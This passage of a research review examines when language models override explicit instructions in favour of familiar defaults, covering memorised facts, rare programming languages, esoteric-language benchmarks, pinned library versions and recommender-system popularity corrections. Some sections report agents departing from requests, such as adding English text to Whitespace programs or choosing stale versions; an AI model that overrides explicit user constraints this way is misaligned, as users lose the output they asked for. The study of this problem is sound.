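For every model except Gemini, the log-odds of switching fell clearly as page views rose, by about 0.9 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase. If the odds of the memorised answer rose in proportion to page views, the log-odds model would predict a fall of 2.3, so the effect is in the right direction but only about half as large. However, we have no particular reason to expect exact proportionality, and it is reasonable for models to rely more on memory for famous subjects.

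The gradient disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the document. On a sample of 100 questions, all five models then gave the document's answer almost every time, however famous the subject. This is the best evidence here about explicit instructions, and it suggests that in recent models an instruction can override even a very well-known fact. The log-odds model fits this result only if $s$ is large. An $s$ of 12, for example, gives 94 per cent compliance even with a prior of 0.01 per cent. But the task was very easy, since the models only had to repeat a name from the sentence in front of them. Writing a long program in an unusual style gives a model many more chances to fall back on the default.

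Jeripity Venkata also gave the opposite instruction, to ignore the document and answer from memory. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini then followed the document only 8, 6 and 12 per cent of the time, but Llama did so 51 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 71 per cent. DeepSeek's rate was 77 per cent on obscure subjects and 39 per cent on famous ones. The instruction asked for the memorised answer, so these failures can't be cases of a familiar answer overriding an instruction. DeepSeek had answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly without a document, so it often had no reliable answer to recall.

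### Requests that are unusual in their setting

Python programmers usually write variable names in snake case (`total_price`), while Java programmers use camel case (`totalPrice`). If a model was trained on Java code, its training data contains many examples of camel case, so a request for camel case in Python is unusual only for that language.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked models to write Python in both snake case and camel case. Most of the models had difficulty with camel case, and some, such as CodeLlama and WizardCoder, used it less than 30 per cent of the time when told to. This test measures compliance with an explicit constraint, and following the constraint takes almost no skill. Some models also kept writing `for` loops when the prompt demanded `while` loops.

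These models are now old, and the strongest models of the time already did much better. On an overall naming score that covers both snake case and camel case, CodeLlama 34B got 21.9, GPT-4o got 78.6 and o1-mini got 80.7. If the two styles count equally, a model that always wrote snake case could score at most 50, so GPT-4o and o1-mini must often have used camel case when asked. Training on many kinds of instructions seems to have helped more than training on code alone.

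In the same study, the researchers changed exposure directly by training one copy of a 7-billion-parameter code model on the standard solutions to the test problems, and another on the same amount of unrelated code. After a single pass through the solutions, compliance with requests for comments fell from 47 to 2.4 per cent. We would expect this drop if memorising the usual solution strengthens the default. However, the training may also have damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions, because it rewarded reproducing fixed answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the model similar instructions on problems whose solutions it had not memorised.

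Requests to use particular pronouns are unusual, and some of the pronouns are themselves rare. In *MISGENDERED* (2023), Hossain, Dev and Singh stated a person's pronouns in the prompt and had models fill in a missing pronoun. The models of the time did best with "he" and "she". They chose singular "they" correctly about a third of the time, and new pronouns such as "xe" less than a tenth of the time. This fits the prediction that compliance falls as the requested option gets rarer, but a model may also not know the forms of a new pronoun. Showing the models a few solved examples helped, which suggests that lack of knowledge was part of the problem. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) updated the test for newer models such as GPT-4o and found clear progress on "he", "she" and "they", but uneven results for new pronouns.

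Models can also favour a more common language over the one requested. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 languages, using prompts written in the desired language and English prompts that asked for a reply in another language. Models whose training focused on English were more likely to answer in the wrong language, and training on several languages reduced the problem. The tests with an explicit request are better evidence about compliance, because a prompt written in Turkish only implies that the reply should be in Turkish.

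### Accuracy on rare material

Some well-known results about rarity concern accuracy rather than compliance. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The steps are identical in both cases, so the probability of the answer affected how well the model carried them out.

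A 2024 follow-up by the same group found that o1 did much better than earlier models on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. Decoding a message wrongly is not an override, because the model attempted the task the user requested. But a model that drifts towards familiar text while decoding may also do so while writing in a rare style, and researchers can easily mistake these errors for overrides.

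### Rare words as stronger cues

The predicted curve assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an instruction is equally strong for common and rare options. People mention Python for many reasons, but someone who writes "Fortran" in a request for code very probably wants Fortran. By Bayes' rule, naming an option should then be stronger evidence that the user wants it when the option is rare.

A study of grammar supports this idea indirectly. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) analysed 707 everyday English conversations in which 16 Llama and Gemma models had supplied one speaker's later replies. All 16 models reused grammatical rules, such as forming a noun phrase from an article and a noun, more often from the previous speaker's turn than from an unrelated conversation, and the difference was greater for rarer rules. With each tenfold fall in a rule's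 frequency, the previous turn's effect on the log-odds of using that rule grew by about 0.5 to 1.2.

Suppose instructions behaved the same way, and $s$ grew by 1 for each tenfold fall in the prior. Starting from $s = 6$ at a prior of 10 per cent, compliance at priors of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent would be 92, 75 and 45 per cent, instead of the 80, 29 and 4 per cent expected if $s$ stayed at 6. Compliance would still fall as the requested option got rarer, but much more slowly.

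This is only an analogy, because the models were continuing a conversation and nobody had told them to copy its grammar. Rare constructions may also recur because they belong to particular topics, and a reply normally stays on the previous turn's topic. Still, the result is a reason not to assume context has less influence on rare options.

Rarity could matter more during training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the model should switch to the hammer after the key fails twice. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could decide how often the model saw this switch.

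Reinforcement learning taught the switch from the key to the hammer in 9 of 10 runs when 1 in 23 decisions after two failures showed it, provided the model made only a few attempts at each problem before an update. None of 90 runs learned the switch when 1 in 232 or fewer of those decisions showed it. Training reduced the small probability the models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key. With four to eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at 1 in 232.

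In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during this training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 points because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool. The models were responding to failed attempts, not instructions, but compliance could spread in a similar way. A model that learns the general habit of doing what the user says doesn't need practice with every rare option. Without that habit, more exposure to one rare option may help only with that option.

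### Larger models

Larger models memorise more, which strengthens familiar answers, but they also tend to be better at following instructions. Early studies found cases in which memorisation had the stronger effect. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe one from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to end a famous saying with a different word, for example by completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder".

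*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Python programs that begin by swapping two built-in functions, so that `len` prints and `print` measures length. The models kept using both names in the normal way, and some became more confident in the wrong continuation as they grew. The swap is part of the program rather than an instruction from the user, so this tests whether a model takes a changed rule into account.

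Larger models have mostly done better in tests with direct instructions. In *Nevermind*, Kim (2024) inserted into a long text a sentence stating that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in a park. The prompt asked for the best thing to do but banned the word "sandwich". Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters used the word anyway, while GPT-4 did best. Another prompt presented Charles Darwin and Jane Austen as the stars of the film *Titanic* and told the model not to correct this. Medium-sized models often gave the false names but then added the real ones. Each result rests on one question, because Kim varied only the length of the text and the position of the sentence. The models also differed in much more than size. Farajidizaji and Raina's results for Qwen3.5 are better evidence because they compare sizes within one family, and the largest models usually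 complied best.

The experiment with false capitals helps to explain why the findings differ. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, across all 31 models, larger ones relied more on memory, but their prompts contained no instruction to do otherwise. Further training made Qwen3 models less likely to give memorised answers, by an average of 13 points, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 more likely to, by 21 points.

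Model size doesn't determine whether a model gives the familiar answer. A larger model may be more likely than a smaller one to stick with a fact when the prompt merely contradicts it, but also more likely to disregard that fact when the user tells it to.

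## Unfamiliar programming languages and pinned library versions

A model asked to write a program in a rare language can fail by using a common language instead, or by writing incorrect code in the rare one. Most studies count only working programs, so their scores don't distinguish between these failures.

### Five languages that almost nobody uses

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on esoteric programming languages, which have almost no practical use. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Unlambda has functions but no variables. A Shakespeare program looks like a play in which the characters' speeches set each other's values.

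The benchmark has the same 80 problems in every language, ranging from printing a greeting to classic algorithms. A program has to produce exactly the right output on all six tests. Each prompt included documentation for the language and an instruction to output only valid code in it. The table shows the best score by any of five models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting ("xhigh") and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The project counts are for GitHub in May 2026.

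| Language | GitHub projects labelled with it | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many projects as the esoteric languages. The highest score was 11.2 per cent, which GPT-5.4 reached by solving 9 of 80 problems, all from the easiest of four levels. It saw the results of its failed attempts and could revise its answers up to five times.

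Sharma and Chopra found two patterns in GPT-5.4's failures. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs ran but often gave the wrong output. It typically had the right algorithm but made a mistake implementing it, such as moving one memory cell too far. In the other three languages, 70 to 100 per cent of its attempts were not valid programs. Its Shakespeare programs, for example, let characters speak before introducing them.

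Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to models having seen enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to learn the grammar, but not enough of the other three languages. The project counts don't fit this explanation well, because Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 and Brainfuck has over 20 times as many. These scores therefore can't be used to test the predicted curve for rare requests.

In one version of the test, the prompt included three solved examples, which raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. According to the published list, those examples were among the 80 test problems, so a model could have solved three problems by copying, yet every model still scored zero in Whitespace. Part of the difficulty may therefore have been writing long stretches of invisible characters, regardless of how well the models knew the language.

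### Did the models answer in the wrong language?

Sharma and Chopra classify failures by whether the program was invalid, crashed or gave the wrong output. They have no category for answers written in a language other than the one requested, which could be hard to spot. Brainfuck ignores every character except its eight commands, so a Python script might run as a meaningless Brainfuck program and be counted as wrong output.

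But the mistakes they describe occur in programs written in the requested language. If a Brainfuck program moves one cell too far, the model has made an error, but it has still used Brainfuck rather than switching to Python. Most of these failures therefore look like inability rather than overrides.

The case closest to an override involves the programming language Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra explicitly told models to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, with no comments or formatting marks. Models still wrote visible text, most often the marks that chat assistants put around code. In one example, GPT-5.4 added an introduction in English.

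These models probably couldn't write a working Whitespace program without tools, but they could have left out an English introduction. The visible text looks like a habit from chat training, where code usually comes with an explanation and formatting marks. Sharma and Chopra don't report how often it appeared. They could check whether the models were overriding the instruction by asking them for a meaningless string of spaces and tabs. If a model could produce that string but still added visible text to its programs, it would be breaking a rule it could follow.

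### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

Models scored higher in a June 2026 follow-up that gave them tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The agents could run code any number of times, keep useful files from earlier problems and submit up to three answers to each problem.

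| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

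The strongest agents often wrote programs to generate the esoteric code instead of writing it themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two whole numbers, its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that tracked the memory cells and printed the Brainfuck code. The result was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. Opus reused the Python code on later problems.

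Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. The rules allowed it, but the prompt didn't suggest it. When they required the agents to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 problems to 29 and Opus's from 64 to 27.

This changes the explanation for the earlier failures. Writing a Python program that produces correct Brainfuck requires knowing what the Brainfuck commands do, so the strongest models evidently understood the language, at least with a reference sheet in the prompt. Their main difficulty was keeping track of thousands of symbols without named variables. That difficulty comes from Brainfuck's design and would remain even if the language were as common as Python.

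The drop may overstate the benefit of generating code, because Sharma and colleagues enforced the ban by taking away the agents' access to the command line, which has other uses, such as running many tests at once. And because the agents couldn't break the rule, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have obeyed it.

The agents needed a language they could use well, but it didn't have to be Python, which models usually choose unprompted. When Sharma and colleagues told them to write the generator in JavaScript or Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79 Brainfuck problems, respectively, and Opus solved 63 and 55.

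Again, a language's rarity does not predict the score. In a collection of public code, Sharma and colleagues found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, and one Shakespeare file for every 10 million. Yet Sonnet solved 70 per cent of the problems in Shakespeare and only 15 per cent in Brainfuck. Shakespeare code resembles English sentences, which probably makes it easier for a language model to write, even if the model has seen very few examples.

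### When the detour respects the request

If a user asks for a Brainfuck program, one generated by a Python script meets the constraint. The program runs without Python, and the user may never need to know how the agent produced it. A generator is almost necessary for Whitespace, because ordinary editing tools can easily corrupt code made of invisible characters.

Using a Python program to generate Brainfuck code breaks the constraint if the user also specified the method. For example, a teacher might ask an agent to write Brainfuck by hand to show students how to plan the use of memory cells. A generated program would defeat that purpose, even if it passed every test. An agent also fails to comply if it delivers the Python generator without the Brainfuck program.

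A request for a language that people maintain is harder to judge. Suppose a laboratory asks for a Fortran program and the agent writes a Python script that generates it. The output is valid Fortran, but it may be long and repetitive, and editing the Python script may be the easiest way to change it. The laboratory's Fortran programmers would then depend on Python, which they had tried to avoid. A request for Fortran normally implies code that a person can read and edit, so an agent should write the Fortran directly if it can. Otherwise, it should say that it used a generator and supply both the generator and its output.

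Using Python for a temporary draft is less of a problem. If the agent works out an algorithm in Python and then writes a normal Fortran program, the user gets what they asked for, though perhaps more slowly.

### Advice and working code

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether weaker agents did badly because they hadn't thought of generating the code. In one condition, they gave three agents written advice based on Opus's work, including to write Python that generates the program. In another, they added a small library of helper code but no solutions to the problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

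| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made little difference, but the library helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini a great deal. For Brainfuck, the library included code for assigning memory cells and for decimal arithmetic. The two agents could build working programs from this code but had trouble writing it themselves. Haiku couldn't do much even with the library.

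The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 mini solved 49 more problems with the library for that language than with advice alone, but the library contained only a simulator for running programs, and the agents could already run them with the official interpreter.

Of the four conditions for an override, these agents mostly failed the one on ability, so repeating the instruction to use Brainfuck would not have helped them. The Brainfuck results also show that ability depends on what the agent has to work with, since Sonnet could solve most of the problems once it had a few pages of suitable code. A model that fails to use a rare language when tested without tools may still be able to use it with them.

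### Less common languages in ordinary use

Rust and OCaml are better than esoteric languages for studying the effect of rarity, because people use them for real software, whereas esoteric languages are deliberately awkward as well as rare. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, the July 2026 study in which some agents wrote a Python prototype first, tested five models on 100 competition problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Success rates were similar across the languages, except that Google's Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml.

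The difference was mainly in effort. On the same problem, the agents produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, depending on the model. Exposure during training may explain some of this. One public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also used 1.34 times as many tokens in Java as in Python.

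The Python prototypes were part of an attempt to comply. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 spent 12 turns solving one problem in Python before writing it in OCaml. On another problem, GLM-5.2 spent 11 turns testing its ideas in Python and then wrote a Rust program that worked immediately. The study doesn't report how common such detours were.

Gemma's failures in OCaml also look like inability. The OCaml compiler rejected 92 per cent of its failed attempts. On one problem, Gemma kept the same algorithm through 14 unsuccessful revisions, some exact copies of earlier ones. When it finally identified the OCaml error, the program passed every test with that same algorithm.

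The agents had a strong incentive to use the requested language, because the prompt gave the command that would compile their program. The prompt also told them to submit as soon as the tests passed, but Gemma often kept revising for hundreds or thousands of tokens afterwards. This difference suggests that agents may follow a language constraint better when breaking it causes an immediate error. A test of whether models override language instructions should therefore include tasks where a Python answer would also run.

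*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* covers many more tasks and reports that models' code succeeded more often in popular programming languages and frameworks (collections of ready-made code for building applications). This is evidence that models are better at popular options, but it doesn't show that they ignore requests for unpopular ones.

### Who chose the version?

Old library versions are a subtler test than rare languages because the code for two versions may look almost identical, yet a function or argument that exists in one may be missing from the other. Many projects therefore pin a version, or fix it in a configuration file. How to interpret code that doesn't match the pinned version depends on who chose that version.

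| Who chose the version | Example | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in the prompt | "Use version 2.1" | An override, if the model knew how to use 2.1 and had registered the request |
| The project, in its files | A file that pins version 2.1 | The agent broke an implied constraint or didn't check the file |
| Nobody | A request for a feature that needs some library | The model filled a gap, perhaps badly |

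### Code for an older version

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues, 2026) introduces VersionExec, a test made up of 316 Python tasks. Each task has two environments, one with older library versions and one with newer ones, and the model's code has to pass tests in the environment provided. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that passed. In the "version stated" columns, the prompt gave the library's name and version.

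| Model | Older, no version stated | Older, version stated | Newer, no version stated | Newer, version stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.68 | 26.46 | 34.81 | 35.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.65 | 28.61 | 36.84 | 36.14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.54 | 35.34 | 41.35 | 44.30 |

When the prompt didn't state a version, each model did about 10 points worse in the older environment, as we would expect if models write code for newer versions by default. This isn't an override, because the prompt didn't ask for an older version.

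Stating the older version raised the scores by only 2 to 4 points. Some of the remaining failures could be overrides, but others probably happened because the model didn't know how the older version worked. Le-Anh and colleagues also tested a system that finds relevant source code in the installed library and adds it to the prompt. It raised the scores in the older environment by 5 to 6 points compared with no information. The larger gain suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem.

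To identify overrides, the researchers would have to count how often a model used a newer function after the prompt had specified an older version, but they report only the types of error. When the prompt stated the version, 421 of 712 failures came from code that ran but gave a wrong result, which can happen because of a change between versions or an ordinary programming mistake.

An example from Le-Anh and colleagues shows how a convention can mislead a model that lacks information. The code had to call a w3lib function that takes an argument called `baseurl`. The model wrote `base_url`, and the program crashed. They present this as a version problem, but Python programmers would normally write a two-word name as `base_url`, so the model may have guessed the conventional spelling without having any particular version in mind. The prompt didn't show the correct name, so there was no explicit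 constraint to override.

### Outdated versions that the agent chose

Coding agents often choose an outdated library version when nobody specifies one. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, November 2026) tested two agents on 60 tasks that called for a feature without naming a library or version. It counted a version as stale if the project's files would not install the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29 per cent), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39 per cent).

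The rates varied widely between tools. Both agents chose stale versions in all 30 of their runs with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. For instance, they wrote version 4 of one common component when version 7.0.1 was available. GitHub Actions has no command that looks up the latest version, so the agents relied on memory. Without those runs, the average rates fall to 10 per cent for Opus and 22 per cent for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose a stale version for Python or JavaScript packages, mostly because they used commands that find the latest release automatically.

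A strong default does little harm if the agent routinely looks up the current version. Opus checked the online catalogue in 24 of 30 runs with the Java tool Maven and had 6 stale results, while DeepSeek checked in 14 and had 19. Lookups didn't always help, though. DeepSeek once saw that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Not every stale version was a mistake, because the agents deliberately chose some older versions to keep software compatible.

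None of these choices overrides an instruction. The study also tested something closer to an instruction, a program called YUL that blocks a stale version and names the one to use instead. The agents then switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs with Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek, so the old version was evidently a weak default that they could abandon when given a specific correction. However, YUL also checks each new attempt, so these figures measure compliance with an enforced rule.

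A rule to always use the latest version is suitable only when the agent chose the version itself. If the user has deliberately pinned an older version, an agent following the rule would break that constraint.

### A Django version that was too new

Models can drift towards newer software as well as older, even though more text exists about older software. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a set of software tasks for coding agents, includes a case where a project had pinned one version of Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, but the agent assumed a newer one.

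This doesn't fit a simple preference for the most common version, since a newer release has had less time to accumulate examples. The agent's assumption could also have come from a habit of using whatever was current when its training data ended. That habit would lead it to choose versions that are too new for an old project but outdated for one started today. It would also explain why the models in VersionExec did worse with older libraries.

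A single case can't show whether a model used the wrong version out of habit, and it may not be an override at all if the agent never read the file that pinned the version. To test this directly, researchers could find the version a model uses by default, then ask it for one older and one newer version that it has shown it can use. If the model's mistakes match the default in both cases, habit is the likely cause. Counting the examples of each version in the training data would then show whether the default is the most common version or just a recent one.

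## Correcting for popularity: methods from recommender systems

Designers of recommender systems have many ways to stop popular items from crowding out the rest. Their methods change how much each training example counts, what training penalises, the order of the final list of recommendations, or the part of an item's score that comes from its popularity. Each method has a rough counterpart in language models. A correction for overrides should, for example, make a model write Fortran more often when a user asks for it, without changing what it does when the user names no language.

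### Inverse propensity weighting

People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so recorded ratings are a biased sample of what everyone would think of every film. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which medical researchers use when patients did not receive their treatments at random. The propensity $P_{u,i}$ is the probability that the data include user $u$'s rating of item $i$. The formula estimates a system's average error over all users and items:

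$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

Here $U$ is the number of users, $I$ the number of items and $\delta_{u,i}$ the error in the system's prediction. Dividing by the propensity lets each recorded rating represent similar ones that are missing.

Suppose 1,000 people could each rate two films, a hit and an obscure one, and the system's predictions are much worse for the obscure film.

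| | Hit | Obscure film |
|---|---:|---:|
| Propensity | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Recorded ratings | 500 | 50 |
| Error per rating, in stars | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight of each rating | 2 | 20 |
| Total weighted error | 500 | 2,000 |

The plain average error over the 550 recorded ratings is 0.64 stars, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. The weighted estimate is $2{,}500/2{,}000 = 1.25$ stars, which equals the true average over all 2,000 combinations of person and film. Training can use the same weights, so that a mistake on the obscure film counts ten times as much as an equal mistake on the hit.

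The method's weakness is that it relies heavily on a few ratings. If 60 people happened to rate the obscure film instead of 50, the estimate would rise to 1.45. If the designer instead wrongly set the film's propensity to 0.1, the estimate would fall to 0.75. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, warns that the method is guaranteed to remove bias only when the propensities are right. In Schnabel and colleagues' tests, even poor propensity estimates worked better than no weighting.

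On a set of song ratings from Yahoo, weighting reduced the mean squared error on randomly chosen songs from 1.89 to 0.99. The propensities in that experiment depended on how many stars a listener gave, not on how popular the song was. The result therefore shows that weighting can correct a biased sample, but provides little evidence about popularity bias.

Developers can do the equivalent for a language model by giving rare material more weight in training. Suppose that, in the training data, 95 of every 100 responses to a certain kind of request are in Python and 5 are in Fortran. If developers give each Fortran program 19 times the weight, the model minimises its average penalty by giving each language a probability of 50 per cent. This weakens the Python default for everyone, including people who never mentioned Fortran.

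Developers could instead give more weight to examples in which a user makes an unusual request and the response meets it. That would train the model to follow such requests without making Fortran more likely in general. This seems promising because the models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained learned a rare change of strategy more readily when it appeared more often in training. But repeating a few examples many times also repeats any mistakes in them, much as a few heavily weighted ratings can distort a recommender system.

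### Penalties during training

A designer can also add a penalty for popularity to the training objective. Abdollahpouri (2019), in *Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems*, describes a penalty he developed with Burke and Mobasher. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of imbalance, where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up. The imbalance is the share of pairs in a recommendation list whose two items are both popular or both from the long tail. In a list of nine hits and one obscure film, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so the imbalance is 0.8. With five of each, it falls to 0.44, the minimum for ten items. The penalty therefore pushes every list towards an equal split, including lists for people who only like hits.

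*Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation* (2020) avoids a fixed boundary between popular and unpopular items. It first shows how strongly popularity can outweigh a person's own choices. On one set of film ratings, a standard algorithm scored pairs of films, each with one film that a user had rated and one that they hadn't. It scored the rated film higher 98 per cent of the time when that film was the more popular of the two, but only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, when it was the less popular.

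The remedy is to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L + \lambda\,\left|\mathrm{corr}(e, s)\right|$$

where $L$ is the usual training error, $e$ contains the errors on individual examples and $s$ contains the popularity of the items in them. If the algorithm is more accurate for popular items, its errors correlate with popularity and the penalty rises. With this penalty, accuracy fell on the ordinary test set. It fell less on a test set with the same number of ratings for every item, which suggests that some of the original accuracy came from simply favouring hits.

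Image classifiers use a more direct correction called logit adjustment. A logit is the score a network gives an option before it converts the scores into probabilities. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes a system for identifying snakes, trained on 6,472 images of the most common species and only 5 of the rarest. The system picks the species $y$ with the highest value of

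$$f_y(x) - \tau \ln \pi_y$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the logit for image $x$, $\pi_y$ is the species' share of the training images and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\tau = 1$, the rarest species gains about 7.2 relative to the most common one. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this formula from Bayes' rule and shows that it is the best choice if all classes will be equally common in use.

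That assumption suited the snake contest, which weighted every species equally in its score, but it doesn't suit an assistant. In the earlier example, a model writes Fortran 2 per cent of the time by default and the instruction adds 3 to the log-odds. Removing the prior would raise compliance from 29 to 95 per cent, but it would also make the model write Fortran for half of the people who named no language.

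The correction is also awkward to apply to a language model because the model chooses tokens, not whole programs. Adjusting each token by its frequency would promote rare words and misspellings along with Fortran. Developers would instead need to know how common each kind of program is and spread the adjustment over the tokens that distinguish one kind from another.

### Re-ranking

A re-ranking method leaves the trained system alone and changes the order of its suggestions. Abdollahpouri and colleagues start with a list of 100 items and build a final list of 10, one item at a time. At each step they add the item $v$ with the highest score for user $u$:

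$$(1-\lambda)\,P(v \mid u) + \lambda \sum_{c} P(c \mid u)\, P(v \mid c) \prod_{i \in S}\bigl(1 - P(i \mid c, S)\bigr)$$

$P(v \mid u)$ is the original system's estimate that user $u$ will like item $v$. The sum covers two categories $c$, popular and long-tail. $P(c \mid u)$ is the share of the user's past items in category $c$, and $P(v \mid c)$ is 1 if the item belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the list so far. In the simplest version, the product is 1 if the list has no item from the category yet and 0 otherwise.

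Suppose the list already contains a hit, and the next candidates are another hit with an estimate of 0.5 and an obscure film with an estimate of 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the hit scores $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. If 80 per cent of the user's history is obscure films, the obscure film scores $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.50$ and goes next. If the share is only 10 per cent, the obscure film scores 0.22 and the hit goes next.

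How much this reduces ranking accuracy depends on the data. On a large set of film ratings, Abdollahpouri and colleagues could recommend about 15 per cent of the long-tail catalogue while losing 0.2 per cent in ranking accuracy. On a much sparser set of product reviews, the same coverage reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent.

In April 2026, Schirmer and colleagues built further on the idea of personal taste with SPREE, a method that changes a recommender system's internal state instead of its finished list. They fed the system artificial histories made up only of popular items or only of unpopular ones. The difference between the average internal states for the two sets gave them a direction that represents popularity. For each user, a small statistical model estimates whether the suggestions are too popular or too obscure, and SPREE shifts the internal state accordingly.

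They measured the mismatch by comparing the range of popularity in each person's history with the range in their recommendations. SPREE reduced it by 4 to 16 per cent on four datasets covering places, films and beers. When they instead steered everyone away from popular items by the same amount, the mismatch more than doubled on two of the datasets, partly because the original system already tended to suggest items less popular than people liked on three of the four. A general correction for popularity can therefore move recommendations in the wrong direction.

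The simplest way to re-rank a language model's output is to generate several answers and keep one that meets the constraint. If a model complies 29 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five will comply 82 per cent of the time. Asking for several answers at once, as in verbalized sampling, might produce more varied candidates. Re-ranking works poorly when the default is very strong. At a compliance rate of 2 per cent, even ten attempts would produce a compliant answer only 18 per cent of the time.

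Preference training can build the same selection into the model. For requests that specify Fortran, developers would show the model pairs of equally good programs, one in Fortran and one in Python, and reward it for preferring the Fortran program. They could include the same tasks with no language specified and reward it for preferring Python, so that its default stays the same. Unlike a penalty on popular items, this reward depends on what the user asked for. Dierking and colleagues' models also largely kept their defaults after brief training restored their instruction following.

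### Causal adjustment

An item's popularity can raise its score even when it doesn't suit the user. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, try to separate this direct effect from the user's real interest. They train three components together and multiply the results:

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = m_{ui} \, g_i \, h_u$$

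The match $m_{ui}$ is how well item $i$ suits user $u$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: $g_i$ reflects the item's popularity, and $h_u$ reflects how readily the user interacts with anything at all. Wei and colleagues then ask what the score would be if the system knew nothing about the match, replace $m_{ui}$ with a constant $c$, and subtract the result:

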